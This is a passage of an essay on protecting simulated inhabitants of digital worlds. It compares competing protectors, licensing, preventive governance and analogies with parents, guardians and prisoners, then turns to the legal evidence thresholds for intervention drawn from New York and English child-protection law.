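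Chomanski's argument is much stronger against giving a single agency custody of simulated worlds than against giving it a veto over what their owners do. An inspector who can only forbid floods may fail to protect the villagers, but she can't cause a flood herself. An agency that takes over the computer acquires all of the man's power, and if it has seized a thousand other villages, one corrupt manager could do more harm than the man did.

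Chomanski also dismisses too quickly a proposal by Anders Sandberg, a leading advocate of brain emulation. Sandberg suggests that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help to protect them. Chomanski objects that ordinary, untrustworthy people would have to enforce all this. That is true of the legal protection. Somebody would also have to make the man install a machine that can't run a flood without the villagers' password, but once installed, it would keep working even if every official lost interest.

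### Protectors the inhabitants can dismiss

Chomanski prefers competing protectors. Many sims could earn money through useful work and would spend some of it on security. Firms would compete for their business by offering better protection at lower prices. A sim with a bad protector would be a potential customer for a rival, so firms would have a financial reason to keep watch on one another's clients, even if they weren't kind.

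Sims might also choose their citizenship, and governments that wanted to tax them would then have to treat them well. Chomanski calls this "no protection without taxation". A person who expects to survive as an emulation could hire a protector before being scanned. Chomanski describes these ideas as a sketch that still lacks many details.

The man running the simulation in his spare room could easily defeat a system of competing protectors. The blacksmith can't hire a protector because he doesn't know that the outside world exists. Even if he did, his messages would pass through the man's computer, and the man could answer them himself while pretending to be a security firm. He might also edit the blacksmith to be satisfied with the service. Competition protects people who can compare offers and leave, and the man controls whether the villagers can do either.

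Chomanski answers a version of this worry in a footnote. He says that secrecy would hamper any system of protection, that emulation would probably need too many staff and resources to stay secret, and that protection firms would look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. These replies are plausible for a large company, but they don't apply to one man running a simulated village on one machine, if that ever becomes cheap enough. Even if a firm noticed his electricity use, it would have no right to force its way into his home without a warrant, so the competing protectors would still depend on a public authority with powers of entry.

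Some inhabitants may also be unable to pay for protection. The blacksmith earns coins that exist only in the village, and nobody outside needs his horseshoes. Chomanski's scheme would serve an emulated engineer much better, but she could lose that advantage if her employer made ten thousand copies of her and wages fell. The villagers who most needed protection might be the least able to afford it. A legislature could solve this by making every world-builder pay a fee for each inhabitant and letting the inhabitants choose which firm receives it. Inhabitants could still dismiss a bad protector and would not need to earn money to pay for a new one, though the state would have to collect the fees.

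Letting sims choose their citizenship has a similar weakness. Governments may compete for the sims' taxes, but they may also compete for the businesses that make sims, and the businesses can move first. Chomanski worries about a "race to the bottom" among places that define abuse narrowly to attract research, and admits he doesn't know how to prevent it.

### Suing for those who cannot sue

None of this would work for the village dogs, as Chomanski acknowledges, because an emulated dog can't compare security firms or sign a contract. He suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. This would discourage cruelty and give strangers a reason to look for it. The same rule could help human-like villagers whom their maker has cut off from the outside world.

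It could also let people who discover abuse profit from allowing it to continue. Suppose a technician repairing the man's computer discovers the floods on Monday. If damages grow with the number of floods, she would receive more by waiting until Friday to sue. Chomanski recognizes that plaintiffs would benefit from abuse, and he imagines that companies selling liability insurance to makers might curb the temptation.

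Insurers would help up to a point. Before selling the man a policy, an insurer would want to know how he treats the village, and it might charge him less if he let somebody inspect it. But an insurer loses money only when a court finds abuse, so once it has sold the policy, it may prefer that nobody looks too closely. Courts could deal with the technician more directly by paying a fixed reward for a prompt report and nothing to anyone who knew and waited. The damages could go towards running the village.

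A private right to sue seems a useful addition to public inspection, because a lazy agency could no longer block every case. It doesn't replace the agency, because a technician has to see the floods in a simulation before she can sue over them, and most owners will not invite one in.

### Licensing the maker

Inspections and lawsuits usually begin after someone has suffered. A licence would let officials turn some people away before they created any inhabitants. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) proposed licences for human parents. He argued that the state should license an activity if it can seriously harm others, requires competence to do safely, and has a reasonably reliable test of that competence. Driving and medicine meet these conditions, and he thought raising children did too. He wanted to refuse licences only to people likely to abuse or neglect a child.

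LaFollette's main evidence for a workable test came from Nashville General Hospital, where researchers used a short interview to place 20 percent of the people they questioned in a high-risk group. After a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in this group as among the low-risk parents. Serious harm is rare, however. Suppose it occurs in one low-risk family in a hundred and is five times as common in the high-risk group. Of a thousand families, the test would refuse 200, but serious harm would have occurred in only 10 of those. The other 190 would have been refused a licence needlessly, and serious harm would still have occurred in 8 of the families that passed.

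Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, accepts that any test for licensing parents would turn away many good ones, but he doesn't think this is decisive, because a child's interest in escaping abuse outweighs an adult's interest in raising a child. He worries more about how states would use the power. Australian and Canadian authorities took Indigenous children from their families on a huge scale, and he thinks we should expect a licensing scheme to have similar effects.

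LaFollette points out that adopters already have to pass a demanding investigation, and he argues that it is inconsistent to screen only them. One could also remove the inconsistency by no longer screening adopters. *Right to Adopt* (2023) quotes Elizabeth Bartholet, who wanted officials to presume that would-be adopters are fit and to serve them in order of arrival. The comparison with adoption applies most directly to people who offer to take over a village that a court has seized. The court would be choosing the inhabitants' new keeper, so it could hardly refuse to check who the applicants were.

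Christopher Freiman objects to licensing parents because politics might decide who got a licence, even if experts knew what makes a competent parent. Chomanski extends this objection to sims. LaFollette had already replied that driving tests are open to the same abuse and that applicants could appeal or try again. But few people care which of their neighbours can drive, whereas churches and political parties care a great deal about who raises children. *The Kids Aren't Alright* shows how the standard might expand, since it argues for using licences to keep racists, sexists and homophobes from raising children. Commercial interests could also distort the licensing of simulated worlds, since large games companies might welcome an expensive licence that kept out smaller rivals.

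Enforcement is perhaps the hardest part of licensing parents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Shields describes three methods. The state could sterilise everyone and reverse the operation for those who pass a test, which would violate people's bodily integrity. It could take babies from unlicensed parents at birth, which might lead pregnant women to avoid doctors. Or it could pay people to take the test, which would put most of the pressure on the poor.

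World-builders can't object to licensing on the same grounds as parents. Refusing someone permission to run a simulated village doesn't interfere with their body, and the burden doesn't fall mainly on women. The applicant can still build an empty landscape while reapplying. A licence could also begin with ten inhabitants and allow more if they fared well, whereas parents can't start on a smaller scale than one child. Officials could examine the world as well as its maker. For example, they might require two people to approve any disaster, so that much less would depend on predicting the character of either.

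LaFollette later compared parents with professionals in *Licensing parents revisited* (2010). The comparison fits a company that runs simulated villages for paying customers better than it fits a parent. If the state may require a pharmacist to have a licence to sell pills, it can surely require the company to have one to run those villages.

Unlicensed villages would still be a problem. Pregnancies are hard to hide and hospitals register births, but someone can copy a program in an afternoon without anyone noticing. Once the villagers exist, officials can't enforce the rule by deleting them, and a large fine might leave the owner unable to pay for their electricity. Freiman similarly argues that penalties on unlicensed parents can hurt their children. Licensing would probably work best if it applied to data centres and firms that sell the necessary software, but it would miss people who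 needed neither.

LaFollette was willing to accept a milder scheme, in which licensed parents would pay less tax and protective services would watch unlicensed parents more closely. A similar scheme has some appeal for simulated worlds, because owners who agreed to a check in advance could expect fewer inspections later, and the agency could spend its time on those who refused.

### Not making them yet

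A more cautious policy is to discourage everyone, competent or not, from creating such minds for now. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 essay by an Oxford philosopher, argues that we should not create digital minds until we know how to treat them decently and have resolved to do so. An earlier essay in the same series, *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, calls this approach preventive. Protective governance would instead guard existing digital minds against mistreatment, and integrative governance would give them a place in society, with rights such as owning property or voting. Chomanski's protection market needs a good deal of integration because his sims must be able to earn money and make contracts.

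Preventing the simulated blacksmith from being created has an advantage over any scheme for protecting him, because nobody then has to find him, represent him or pay for his electricity. Prevention may also appeal to people who don't care about digital minds. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* points out that the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes both legal personhood for AI and designing AI systems that would deserve it.

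Chomanski rejects a ban because it would give up any benefits of making sims and might leave the trade to unscrupulous people. The 2026 essay largely avoids this objection by proposing weaker measures. Governments could tax an AI system more heavily the more features it has that suggest a mind with interests of its own. They could also make developers liable for mistreatment and require them to carry insurance. Developers of the systems most likely to have such minds would need a licence, which might depend on giving the system a way to leave, preserving its trained network and interviewing it about its welfare. Many companies might respond to the trouble and expense by building something less likely to suffer.

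Taxes and paperwork would quite likely lead a games company to build villagers that can't suffer, because it needs them to look frightened and has no use for real fear. They are less likely to change the behaviour of a man who wants to see how real people behave in a flood. These measures work on makers who don't care whether their inhabitants can feel, but the cruellest makers want them to. Companies might also learn to hide the features that officials look for, or remove them while leaving the capacity to suffer in place. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* raises this problem itself, and adds that strict rules in one country may send developers to another.

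A reader of that essay objected that waiting could be a "moral waste". If digital minds would mostly enjoy their lives, every year of delay prevents a great many good lives. People who want as much happiness as possible should take this objection seriously. Others will think it better to wait until makers can be fairly confident of avoiding torture, because a simulated blacksmith who is tortured has a complaint, while one who is never created misses nothing.

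*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours ending prevention once certain conditions hold, though it doesn't settle which. One candidate is reliable knowledge of what is good or bad for digital minds. Another is the existence of institutions that would protect their basic interests, so a legislature that chose prevention would still have to decide between Chomanski's competing firms and a single agency, with no inhabitants to consult and no results to learn from. *Digital minds governance*, which draws on interviews with experts, raises the possibility that early policies will be hard to reverse. A legislature worried about this might set up its first protective body for a fixed term. However, prevention can't help the villagers who already exist in the spare room, though it can stop the man from making more.

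## How a world-builder differs from a parent

Anyone who protects the villagers, whether a state agency or a firm they hire, must decide how much to defer to the man who runs the village. Courts defer to parents a good deal, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Parham v. J. R.* (1979), a case about Georgia parents who sought to place their children in state mental hospitals. The Court said that parents have the maturity, experience and judgment that children lack, and that "natural bonds of affection" lead them to act in their children's interests.

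Neither reason obviously applies to the man in the spare room. The blacksmith is as mature as he is, and the man may feel no affection for anybody in the village. He can also rewrite the villagers' minds, create more of them than any family could hold, and keep them apart from the society whose officials would have to protect them. Some of these differences weaken his claim to authority, while others strengthen the case for watching him or make him harder to watch.

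### Adults who cannot leave home

Grotius divided a child's life into three periods. In the first, the child lacks judgment, and its parents control everything it does. In the second, it has mature judgment but still belongs to the household, and, as Franklin-Hall explains, its parents keep authority only over matters that concern the household. In the third, it has moved out and owes its parents honour but not obedience.

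The blacksmith had mature judgment from the start and can never move out, so he is permanently in the position of a grown son living at home. In *On the Duties of Parents and Children*, Pufendorf separated a father's authority to educate his children from his authority as head of a household. A grown son who wants to live on his father's property has to adjust to his father's circumstances. By analogy, the man could decide when to shut the computer down for repairs and how many villagers it can support. Pufendorf also thought grown children should defer to their parents as wiser and ask their consent before marrying. But the man has never lived in the village, so he is unlikely to know better than the blacksmith whom the blacksmith should marry there.

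Pufendorf's terms are tolerable largely because the son can leave. He ought to ask permission first, but his father's authority over him ends once he has his own household. The blacksmith cannot leave, however badly the man runs the simulation. This is a reason for outsiders to check even decisions that a householder would normally make alone.

Locke considered the case of a person who never had a childhood. In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his second treatise, he wrote that Adam had full strength and reason "from the first instant of his being" and could support himself. Only Adam's descendants, who began as infants, needed parents to govern them, and that subjection falls away as they grow up. If Locke is right, nobody has ever had a parent's authority over the blacksmith.

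Although the blacksmith can earn his bread in the village, he is more dependent than Adam in one way, because he can't keep the computer running. But he lacks access rather than judgment. If the man gave him a control panel and taught him to use it, the man would lose much of his remaining authority. No parent can turn a toddler into an adult in an afternoon, but the man might be able to end much of the blacksmith's dependence that quickly. It would be odd if choosing not to gave him a right to rule.

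For those who think that making a being gives authority over it, the blacksmith's age does not matter, since Filmer gives a father the same authority over a son of fifty as over a boy of five. On Blustein's view, the blacksmith's age removes most of the man's claim to authority over him. The blacksmith's small daughter still needs somebody to make decisions for her, but she has parents in the village, so her immaturity gives authority to them and not to the man.

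### What an inhabitant's word is worth

Since the blacksmith is an adult, an inspector might ask him how he is. The Court in *Parham* similarly required an independent examiner to interview the child as part of the review. Children's answers can mislead, because a child may be frightened, loyal or coached. But a daughter coached by her father may still forget what to say or tell a friend the truth. The man in the spare room can alter the blacksmith directly. He can erase the memory of the floods, make the blacksmith enjoy them, or leave him miserable and change only what he says about it.

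Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what such editing might look like. In their story, a firm called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When she makes a choice the engineers dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice holiday. If an inspector asked her at that moment whether she was overworked, she would honestly say no. The engineers also adjust her until the values they want feel authentic to her, and give her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values.

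Owners may also tamper with speech alone. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights, since such claims could attract regulators. A games company might have the opposite incentive and train its villagers to weep convincingly. An inspector therefore learns less from hearing one villager say he is happy and another scream than she would from hearing two children do the same.

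Designed desires are harder to think about, because the blacksmith's contentment could be real. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks whether it would be wrong to create AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve people. He makes the case as favourable to their makers as he can. The servants are roughly as intelligent as humans, enjoy the work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. Nobody overwrote any earlier desires to make them willing. Bales argues that the makers would still have impaired the servants' autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

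One of Bales's reasons is that a servant of this kind has no wishes of its own. It vacuums because somebody else wants a clean room, and all its other aims depend on other people's wishes in the same way. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she has at least some wishes of her own.

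Bales's other reason concerns where a created being's desires come from. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so an outside cause alone can't make someone unfree. Bales borrows a story from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed student, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two women now have much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous. Bales thinks such cases are troubling because they disrespect the person's agency, and that someone who designs a mind as a tool for his own purposes shows the same disrespect. He accepts that a maker may choose a being's goals with its flourishing in mind, if the maker leaves it substantial freedom in how to pursue them. He admits that two of his assumptions are controversial, that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others and that it depends partly on her history.

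Suppose the man gives new villagers a passion for rebuilding, so that they welcome each flood. On Bales's argument, he has wronged them because he chose the passion to suit his own hobby. This doesn't imply that an agency should stop the floods, because Bales is writing about whether to create such beings and sets aside how to treat them once they exist. He also holds that an act can be wrong without leaving anybody worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. She may well be angry, but the wrong wouldn't justify sending a social worker. An agency that acts only on serious harm would have to leave the villagers alone, unless losing their autonomy counts as serious harm in itself.

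The happy rebuilders are also the strongest argument in the man's favor. Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing an AI's motivations is generally wrong, but they worry about makers who engineer consent to misery. They say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially concerned about the temptation to create minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. No agency should accept the consent of a villager who is in agony, even if he sincerely says it is worth it to amuse the man.

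The man's control over minds therefore makes oversight both more necessary and more difficult. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely and accurately, to refuse tasks for good reasons and to say that they want to leave their circumstances. Such a rule would protect the blacksmith only if the man obeyed it, so an inspector would also need a record of every change to the villagers' minds. She might also find a copy of the blacksmith saved before an edit and compare it with the current version, which nobody can do with a child whose father has frightened her into silence.

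### The missing parental instinct

Parents have a great deal of power over a baby, and most of them use it well even when nobody is looking. A mother gets up at three in the morning to feed her son, although no official would know if she let him cry. Among older writers, Pufendorf held that nature gave parents "the tenderest affection" for their children so that they would not neglect them, and Locke held that God gave parents tenderness to temper their power.

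In *Parham*, the Court used parents' affection as a reason to presume that they act well, and noted that the lower court had found no bad faith among the parents in the case. It still required a neutral person, such as a staff physician, to examine each child independently and have the authority to refuse admission. It also wanted someone independent to review periodically whether the child still needed to be in the hospital. If the judges wanted these checks on parents they trusted, similar checks are reasonable for a maker who gives no sign of caring about his inhabitants.

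*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* stresses that nobody at OpenMind, the firm that made Emma, plans to love her, and that the firm can foresee that most of the harms it does her will not be for her benefit. Parents also make children unhappy, for example by taking them to the dentist, but the child usually benefits.

Some world-builders will love their inhabitants. A volunteer who talks to a simulated blacksmith every evening may care for him as much as a parent would. But a court can't assume that makers in general care about their inhabitants, the way it can assume that parents care about their children. The lack of a parental instinct strengthens the case for oversight and weakens the maker's claim to the benefit of the doubt. It doesn't by itself mean that the maker has no authority, since a father who is cold but conscientious keeps his authority over his children.

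### Four hundred inhabitants, or forty thousand

Pregnancy and exhaustion limit how many children two people can have, but a world-builder can copy a simulated village as often as the hardware allows. Bostrom and Shulman call this kind of reproduction rapid, cheap and potentially industrial, and they want to avoid anything like factory farming.

The more inhabitants an owner has, the weaker any claim to authority based on personal care becomes. A father of four knows which of his children is afraid of the dark, but a man with a hundred villages of four hundred people each can't know his inhabitants this way, although he might write software to look after them. Inspection also matters more at this scale, because one bad owner could hurt more people than all the violent parents in a city.

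Large numbers of inhabitants also make inspection slower. If an inspector spent an hour with each inhabitant, one village would take her ten working weeks and a hundred villages nearly twenty years. She could interview a sample instead, and if the villages were exact copies that had not yet diverged, she could inspect just one of them. An agency could also copy the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine. Running the copies would cost money, but so does making villages, and the agency could charge owners per inhabitant.

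Such a charge depends on counting inhabitants, which may not be simple. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists parallel instances of one program among the reasons it is unclear what counts as a separate mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) bases its definition on traits that observers can check, because it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which ones are. An agency could count villagers in the same way, though it would sometimes charge a games company for characters who feel nothing.

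### Children as future citizens

States protect children partly for the sake of everybody else. Pufendorf thought parents should raise a child into a fit member of human society, and in *Prince* Rutledge relied on a similar interest. The blacksmith will never vote, sit on a jury or pay tax outside the village, so taxpayers get nothing back for protecting him. This could make it harder to get and keep funding for oversight.

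The blacksmith's lack of use to the community outside is not a good reason to refuse him protection. States protect a dying man in a hospice, who will not contribute anything more either. Rutledge's opinion also gives some weight to the child's own interest. He wrote that safeguarding children from abuse is "the interest of youth itself, and of the whole community" (reproduced by FindLaw). The blacksmith can share in the first of these interests even if he contributes nothing to the community.

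The difference narrows what officials may demand. A state can require children to learn to read partly because they will help to govern it. If the villagers never join the outer society, officials would have grounds to stop the floods but not to introduce civics lessons. The outer society would have much less reason to prescribe what the village school teaches, and the villagers could decide that themselves.

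If the villagers do join, an emulated engineer who works for outside clients has an ordinary claim to the protection that other workers get. Giving the villagers votes would be more troublesome. Bostrom and Shulman point out that when somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The world-builder could design forty thousand supporters, whereas a father of ten gains little political influence because his children may all grow up to vote against him.

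### Guardians, owners, jailers and rulers

A guardian who manages the affairs of an adult with severe dementia resembles the man in some ways that a parent does not. The ward is already grown up, may depend on the guardian for life, and may never be able to take over. The guardian must also act for the ward's benefit. Locke included such adults in his account of parental power, and thought that people who never gain the use of reason stay under the government of others. But the blacksmith has all the reason he needs, so a guardian for him should have authority only over what he can't reach, such as the power supply and the backups, and should consult him even about those.

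British law on incapacitated adults is useful mainly because courts have had to decide how much a confined person's contentment proves. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court considered two sisters with learning difficulties and a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, all living in care. UK Human Rights Blog's *A gilded cage is still a cage* (2014) explains the Court's view that living arrangements which would deprive a non-disabled person of liberty also deprive a disabled person of it. Lady Hale summed up this view in her remark about the gilded cage, reported in The Independent's *Disabled in care ‘denied human rights,’ Supreme Court rules*. Anyone under continuous supervision and control who was not free to leave counted as confined, and the ruling assumed that someone without legal capacity could not validly consent to confinement.

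The Court unanimously overruled that decision on June 2, 2026. Judges must now weigh many factors, including how far the arrangements are from confinement in a cell, according to the judgment as quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026). A person who lacks legal capacity can validly consent if he has a basic understanding of his living circumstances and shows that he accepts them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

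Under the 2014 rule, even a happy village that the man had never flooded would have counted as confinement. Under the new rule, it might not. But the blacksmith does not know that he lives on a computer, so it is doubtful that he has even a basic understanding of his circumstances. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), also warns staff that compliance is not always consent, and that sedation, fear or pressure may stop people from expressing what they want. Editing an inhabitant's desires casts much more doubt on his consent than sedation does.

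The same guidance says that a person has probably not lost his liberty in the legal sense if his own condition keeps him in one place. The blacksmith could live on other computers, but he can't reach them because the man has not connected his computer to a network. That weakens the argument the man might make, that the blacksmith's own condition keeps him there because he has no body outside the computer.

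Pet ownership is a better model than guardianship for the village dogs. A dog never outgrows its owner, who may buy it for his own purposes and decide where it lives, but he still owes it decent treatment. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think that people who create artificial life may have similar duties. Designed desires are also less worrying in animals. People bred labradors to enjoy retrieving, but Bales does not think this is a strong reason against breeding them, because labradors have plenty of other desires and often want to fetch more than their owners want to throw. An animal-like villager mostly needs a law against cruelty and somebody to enforce it. The ownership model does not suit the blacksmith, whom nobody should be able to breed or sell.

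A prisoner is more like the blacksmith than a child is, because he is an adult with normal judgment who can't leave. His jailer controls his food, his light and his contact with other people, and may be standing nearby when a visitor asks how he is. Emma's situation is even closer to a prisoner's, since her makers confine her, watch her and sometimes trick her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. The lessons of prison inspection therefore carry over quite well, including surprise visits, private interviews and a way to complain that does not pass through the staff.

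Courts imprison people for crimes, but the villagers have committed none, so the comparison with prison doesn't justify confining them. Unlike the villagers, prisoners also remember a life outside and usually have a release date. The comparison fits a contented villager rather badly, but it does fit an adult-minded inhabitant who knows where he is and wants to leave, and it is a reason to let him go if another system can run him.

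None of these relationships accounts for the villagers living together. They trade, marry, quarrel and presumably have some way of settling disputes, so the man is more like the ruler of a small country than the head of a household. Filmer and Hobbes saw no deep difference between the two roles, but Locke did, and so did Grotius in his way. Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius on civil right being derived from civil power* quotes his definition of a state as a "perfect body of free men" who unite to enjoy common rights, and he ranked parents' authority as a lesser right than the state's. If the villagers are a people, they have a claim to govern themselves as well as to be treated kindly. For example, the man might maintain the power supply while an elected village council decided whether it should ever rain heavily.

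Human rulers are much weaker than a world-builder. They live in the same world as their subjects, who can sometimes emigrate or overthrow them. An article on game worlds from the University of Essex discusses whether their makers may insert ideas into the inhabitants' heads, which no human ruler can do directly. A village council that voted against floods would be no use if the world-builder could edit the councillors before the vote, so self-government in the village would depend on somebody outside the simulation preventing such edits.

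The man might want to be called a ruler for a different reason, which is that states are often slower to interfere with a foreign government than with a father. He could claim that what happens in the village is its own internal affair. But a country's right to keep outsiders away belongs to its people at least as much as to its ruler, and the villagers have never had the chance to say whether they want help.

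## How much suspicion justifies stepping in

Suppose a man who runs a simulated village on a computer in his spare room lets slip to his sister that he has "flooded his people again", and she calls a new agency for simulated inhabitants. He may have drowned four hundred people who could feel it, or he may have been playing an ordinary game whose characters feel nothing. The agency has to decide whether her call entitles it to question him, search his computer or take the village away.

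The threshold for intervention depends on both the seriousness of the harm and the strength of the evidence. The sister's call is weak evidence, but of terrible harm. If the man signed a statement that he makes the villagers work on Sundays, the evidence would be excellent, but the agency should still not step in because the harm is too minor.

### How bad the harm must be

A law could let officials overrule a world-builder whenever a different decision would be better for the inhabitants. Lawyers call this a best-interests test, and people often appeal to it when parents refuse medical treatment for a child. Diekema, in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, argues that the test gives too little guidance and doesn't describe the standard people really use. He would replace it with a harm principle. Saunders (2020) explains that under this principle, outsiders may overrule parents who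 expose a child to a significant risk of serious and preventable harm, but not parents who merely fail to choose what is best. Diekema sets eight conditions. According to Physicians Insurance's *Ethical Conflict*, they include that the harm is imminent and that the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it.

The case for a harm principle is even stronger in a simulated village than in a hospital. Parents can choose only among existing treatments, but the man running the village can adjust almost anything, from the length of the winter to the blacksmith's eyesight. His village is never the best he could make it, so a best-interests test would always give officials a reason to overrule him.

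Some ethicists object that "serious harm" is as vague as "best interests". Others think the size of the harm matters less than whether the parent has failed in a duty. On that view, officials could act against an engineer who, out of laziness, left a simulated blacksmith with a slight ache in his hands. She has wronged him, but a lawsuit on his behalf seems a better remedy than intervention by an agency that can take his village away from her.

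English law uses both tests, one after the other. Under section 31 of the *Children Act 1989*, a court may put a child into a council's care only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, "significant harm" that is attributable to the care it receives. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), the judges treat this as a threshold, and a court considers the child's welfare only after finding that the case has crossed it. For the village, this order of questions would stop officials from seizing a dull but harmless world. If they proved the floods, the court could then ask what would be best for the villagers from then on, which might involve more than stopping the floods.

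The Transparency Project, which explains English family law to the public, notes that "harm" includes the damage a child suffers from seeing or hearing someone else ill-treated. A villager who watches from a hill while his neighbours drown would therefore count as a victim. The original government guidance, quoted by Child Protection Resource, warned against compulsory intervention over minor shortcomings, unless together they had "serious and lasting effects" on the child. The requirement that the harm come from the child's care would be easy to meet because the man, unlike a mother whose son catches measles at school, decided that his village would have diseases.

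New York law distinguishes abuse from neglect. According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2021), a parent abuses a child by, among other things, inflicting a physical injury that causes or risks death, serious disfigurement or "protracted impairment of physical or emotional health". A parent neglects a child by failing to exercise "a minimum degree of care" in providing things like food, shelter, schooling or supervision, if the child is harmed as a result or is about to be. Because the law requires only a minimum, a parent can provide much worse care than average without it counting as neglect.

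### Reading a child-abuse statute onto a digital mind

A blogger writing about legal personhood has applied these New York definitions to digital minds. If the law treats a company's one-year-old AI as a person and a minor, the company may have to provide it with food and shelter, which the blogger suggests would mean electricity and computing power. Training that did lasting damage to its emotional health might be child abuse. Letting the public use it might break the state's ban on employing children under fourteen, unless the work qualified under the exceptions for child performers or berry picking.

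Some of the blogger's questions show how badly the statute fits simulated inhabitants. New York protects people under eighteen, but the blacksmith may have been created last year as a man of fifty, and it is unclear which age counts. If the law uses calendar years and the village runs a thousand times faster than the outside world, he will live through 18,000 years before he legally becomes an adult.

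Electricity is also a poor equivalent of food. A child who gets no food for a week starves, but if the man switches the computer off for a week, the blacksmith carries on hammering when it comes back on and notices nothing. The blacksmith also needs bread inside the village, and if the man kept the power on but let the harvest fail every year, he would be starving the blacksmith in the ordinary sense.

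The biggest problem is the word "protracted". Legislators wrote the definition for bodies that stay injured, and apart from deaths and sexual offences it mostly covers lasting damage or the risk of it. The man can break the blacksmith's legs, let him scream for an hour and then restore him from a copy saved that morning, with no fracture and no memory of the pain. The man's lawyer could argue that nothing protracted had happened. A law for simulated inhabitants would have to count the pain itself, even if it left no trace.

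New York's definition of emotional impairment covers "substantially diminished" functioning, including the ability to think and reason. It would apply if an owner edited a simulated blacksmith until he could no longer follow a conversation, but it might not apply if the owner had built him that way, because his abilities would not clearly have been diminished.

Other parts of the statute would carry over almost unchanged. The people it holds responsible include guardians and anyone else in charge of the child's care at the relevant time. A similar clause could cover someone who bought the computer with the villagers on it, or an employee who ran the village at weekends, and no one would need to settle who made the villagers.

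### The ladder of evidence

New York sets a separate standard of evidence for most of the steps officials can take. The process usually starts with a report. The law requires teachers, doctors and some other professionals ("mandated reporters") to report. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021) gives their standard as "reasonable cause to suspect". Under the New York State Senate's *Duties of the child protective service concerning reports of abuse or maltreatment*, the local agency must start investigating within 24 hours and reach a finding within 60 days.

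| Step in New York | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Report by a teacher or doctor | Reasonable cause to suspect abuse or neglect | The reporter |
| Investigation | A report that would amount to abuse or neglect if true | The agency |
| Order to bring the child to an interview | Reasonable cause to suspect danger to life or health | A judge |
| Order to enter the home | Probable cause to believe an abused or neglected child may be there | A judge |
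| Emergency removal | Reasonable cause to believe the danger is imminent, and no time to get a court order | A caseworker or police officer |
| Agency's finding | A fair preponderance of the evidence | The agency |
| Court's finding of abuse or neglect | A preponderance of the evidence | A judge |
| Ending parental rights | Clear and convincing evidence | A judge |

Probable cause, the standard police must meet to get a search warrant, requires specific facts that make wrongdoing fairly likely. A preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely true than false. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a considerably higher standard, though lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial.

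More serious steps don't always require more evidence. A caseworker may remove a child from home on less evidence than the agency needs to record a finding against the parents, because a child in immediate danger can't wait for better evidence. Legislators also change the standards for particular steps. Until the end of 2021, the agency could record a finding on "some credible evidence", a much weaker standard than the current one.

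The standard for ending parental rights comes from *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case involving two parents in Ulster County, New York. State law let a judge permanently end parental rights on a fair preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this standard was too low because it treats two very unequal mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly leaving parental rights in place prolongs an unhappy situation, while wrongly ending them destroys a family unnecessarily. According to the opinion as reproduced by FindLaw, thirty-five states already required more than a preponderance, and federal law required proof beyond reasonable doubt for Native American children. For a finding of neglect, which is less drastic, the New York Court of Appeals (1985) held that a preponderance is constitutionally sufficient.

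A legislature could apply the reasoning in *Santosky* to simulated worlds without adopting its higher standard of proof. Villagers who have never heard of the man who controls their world would lose no relationship if a court permanently ended his control, so a mistake would harm them less than it would harm a child. The man would lose his work and property, which matters, but courts routinely take property on a preponderance of the evidence. If a volunteer had talked to the blacksmith every evening for eleven years, both of them would have a much stronger claim to the higher standard.

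England has fewer legal standards for stepping in. According to Liverpool Safeguarding Children Partnership's *Legal framework for child protection*, a council must make enquiries once it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a local child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A court then needs proof on the balance of probabilities (the English term for a preponderance of the evidence) before it makes a care order. Because likely harm is enough, a similar court for simulations could act against someone who had programmed a flood that hadn't happened yet.

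### Whether a caseworker needs a warrant

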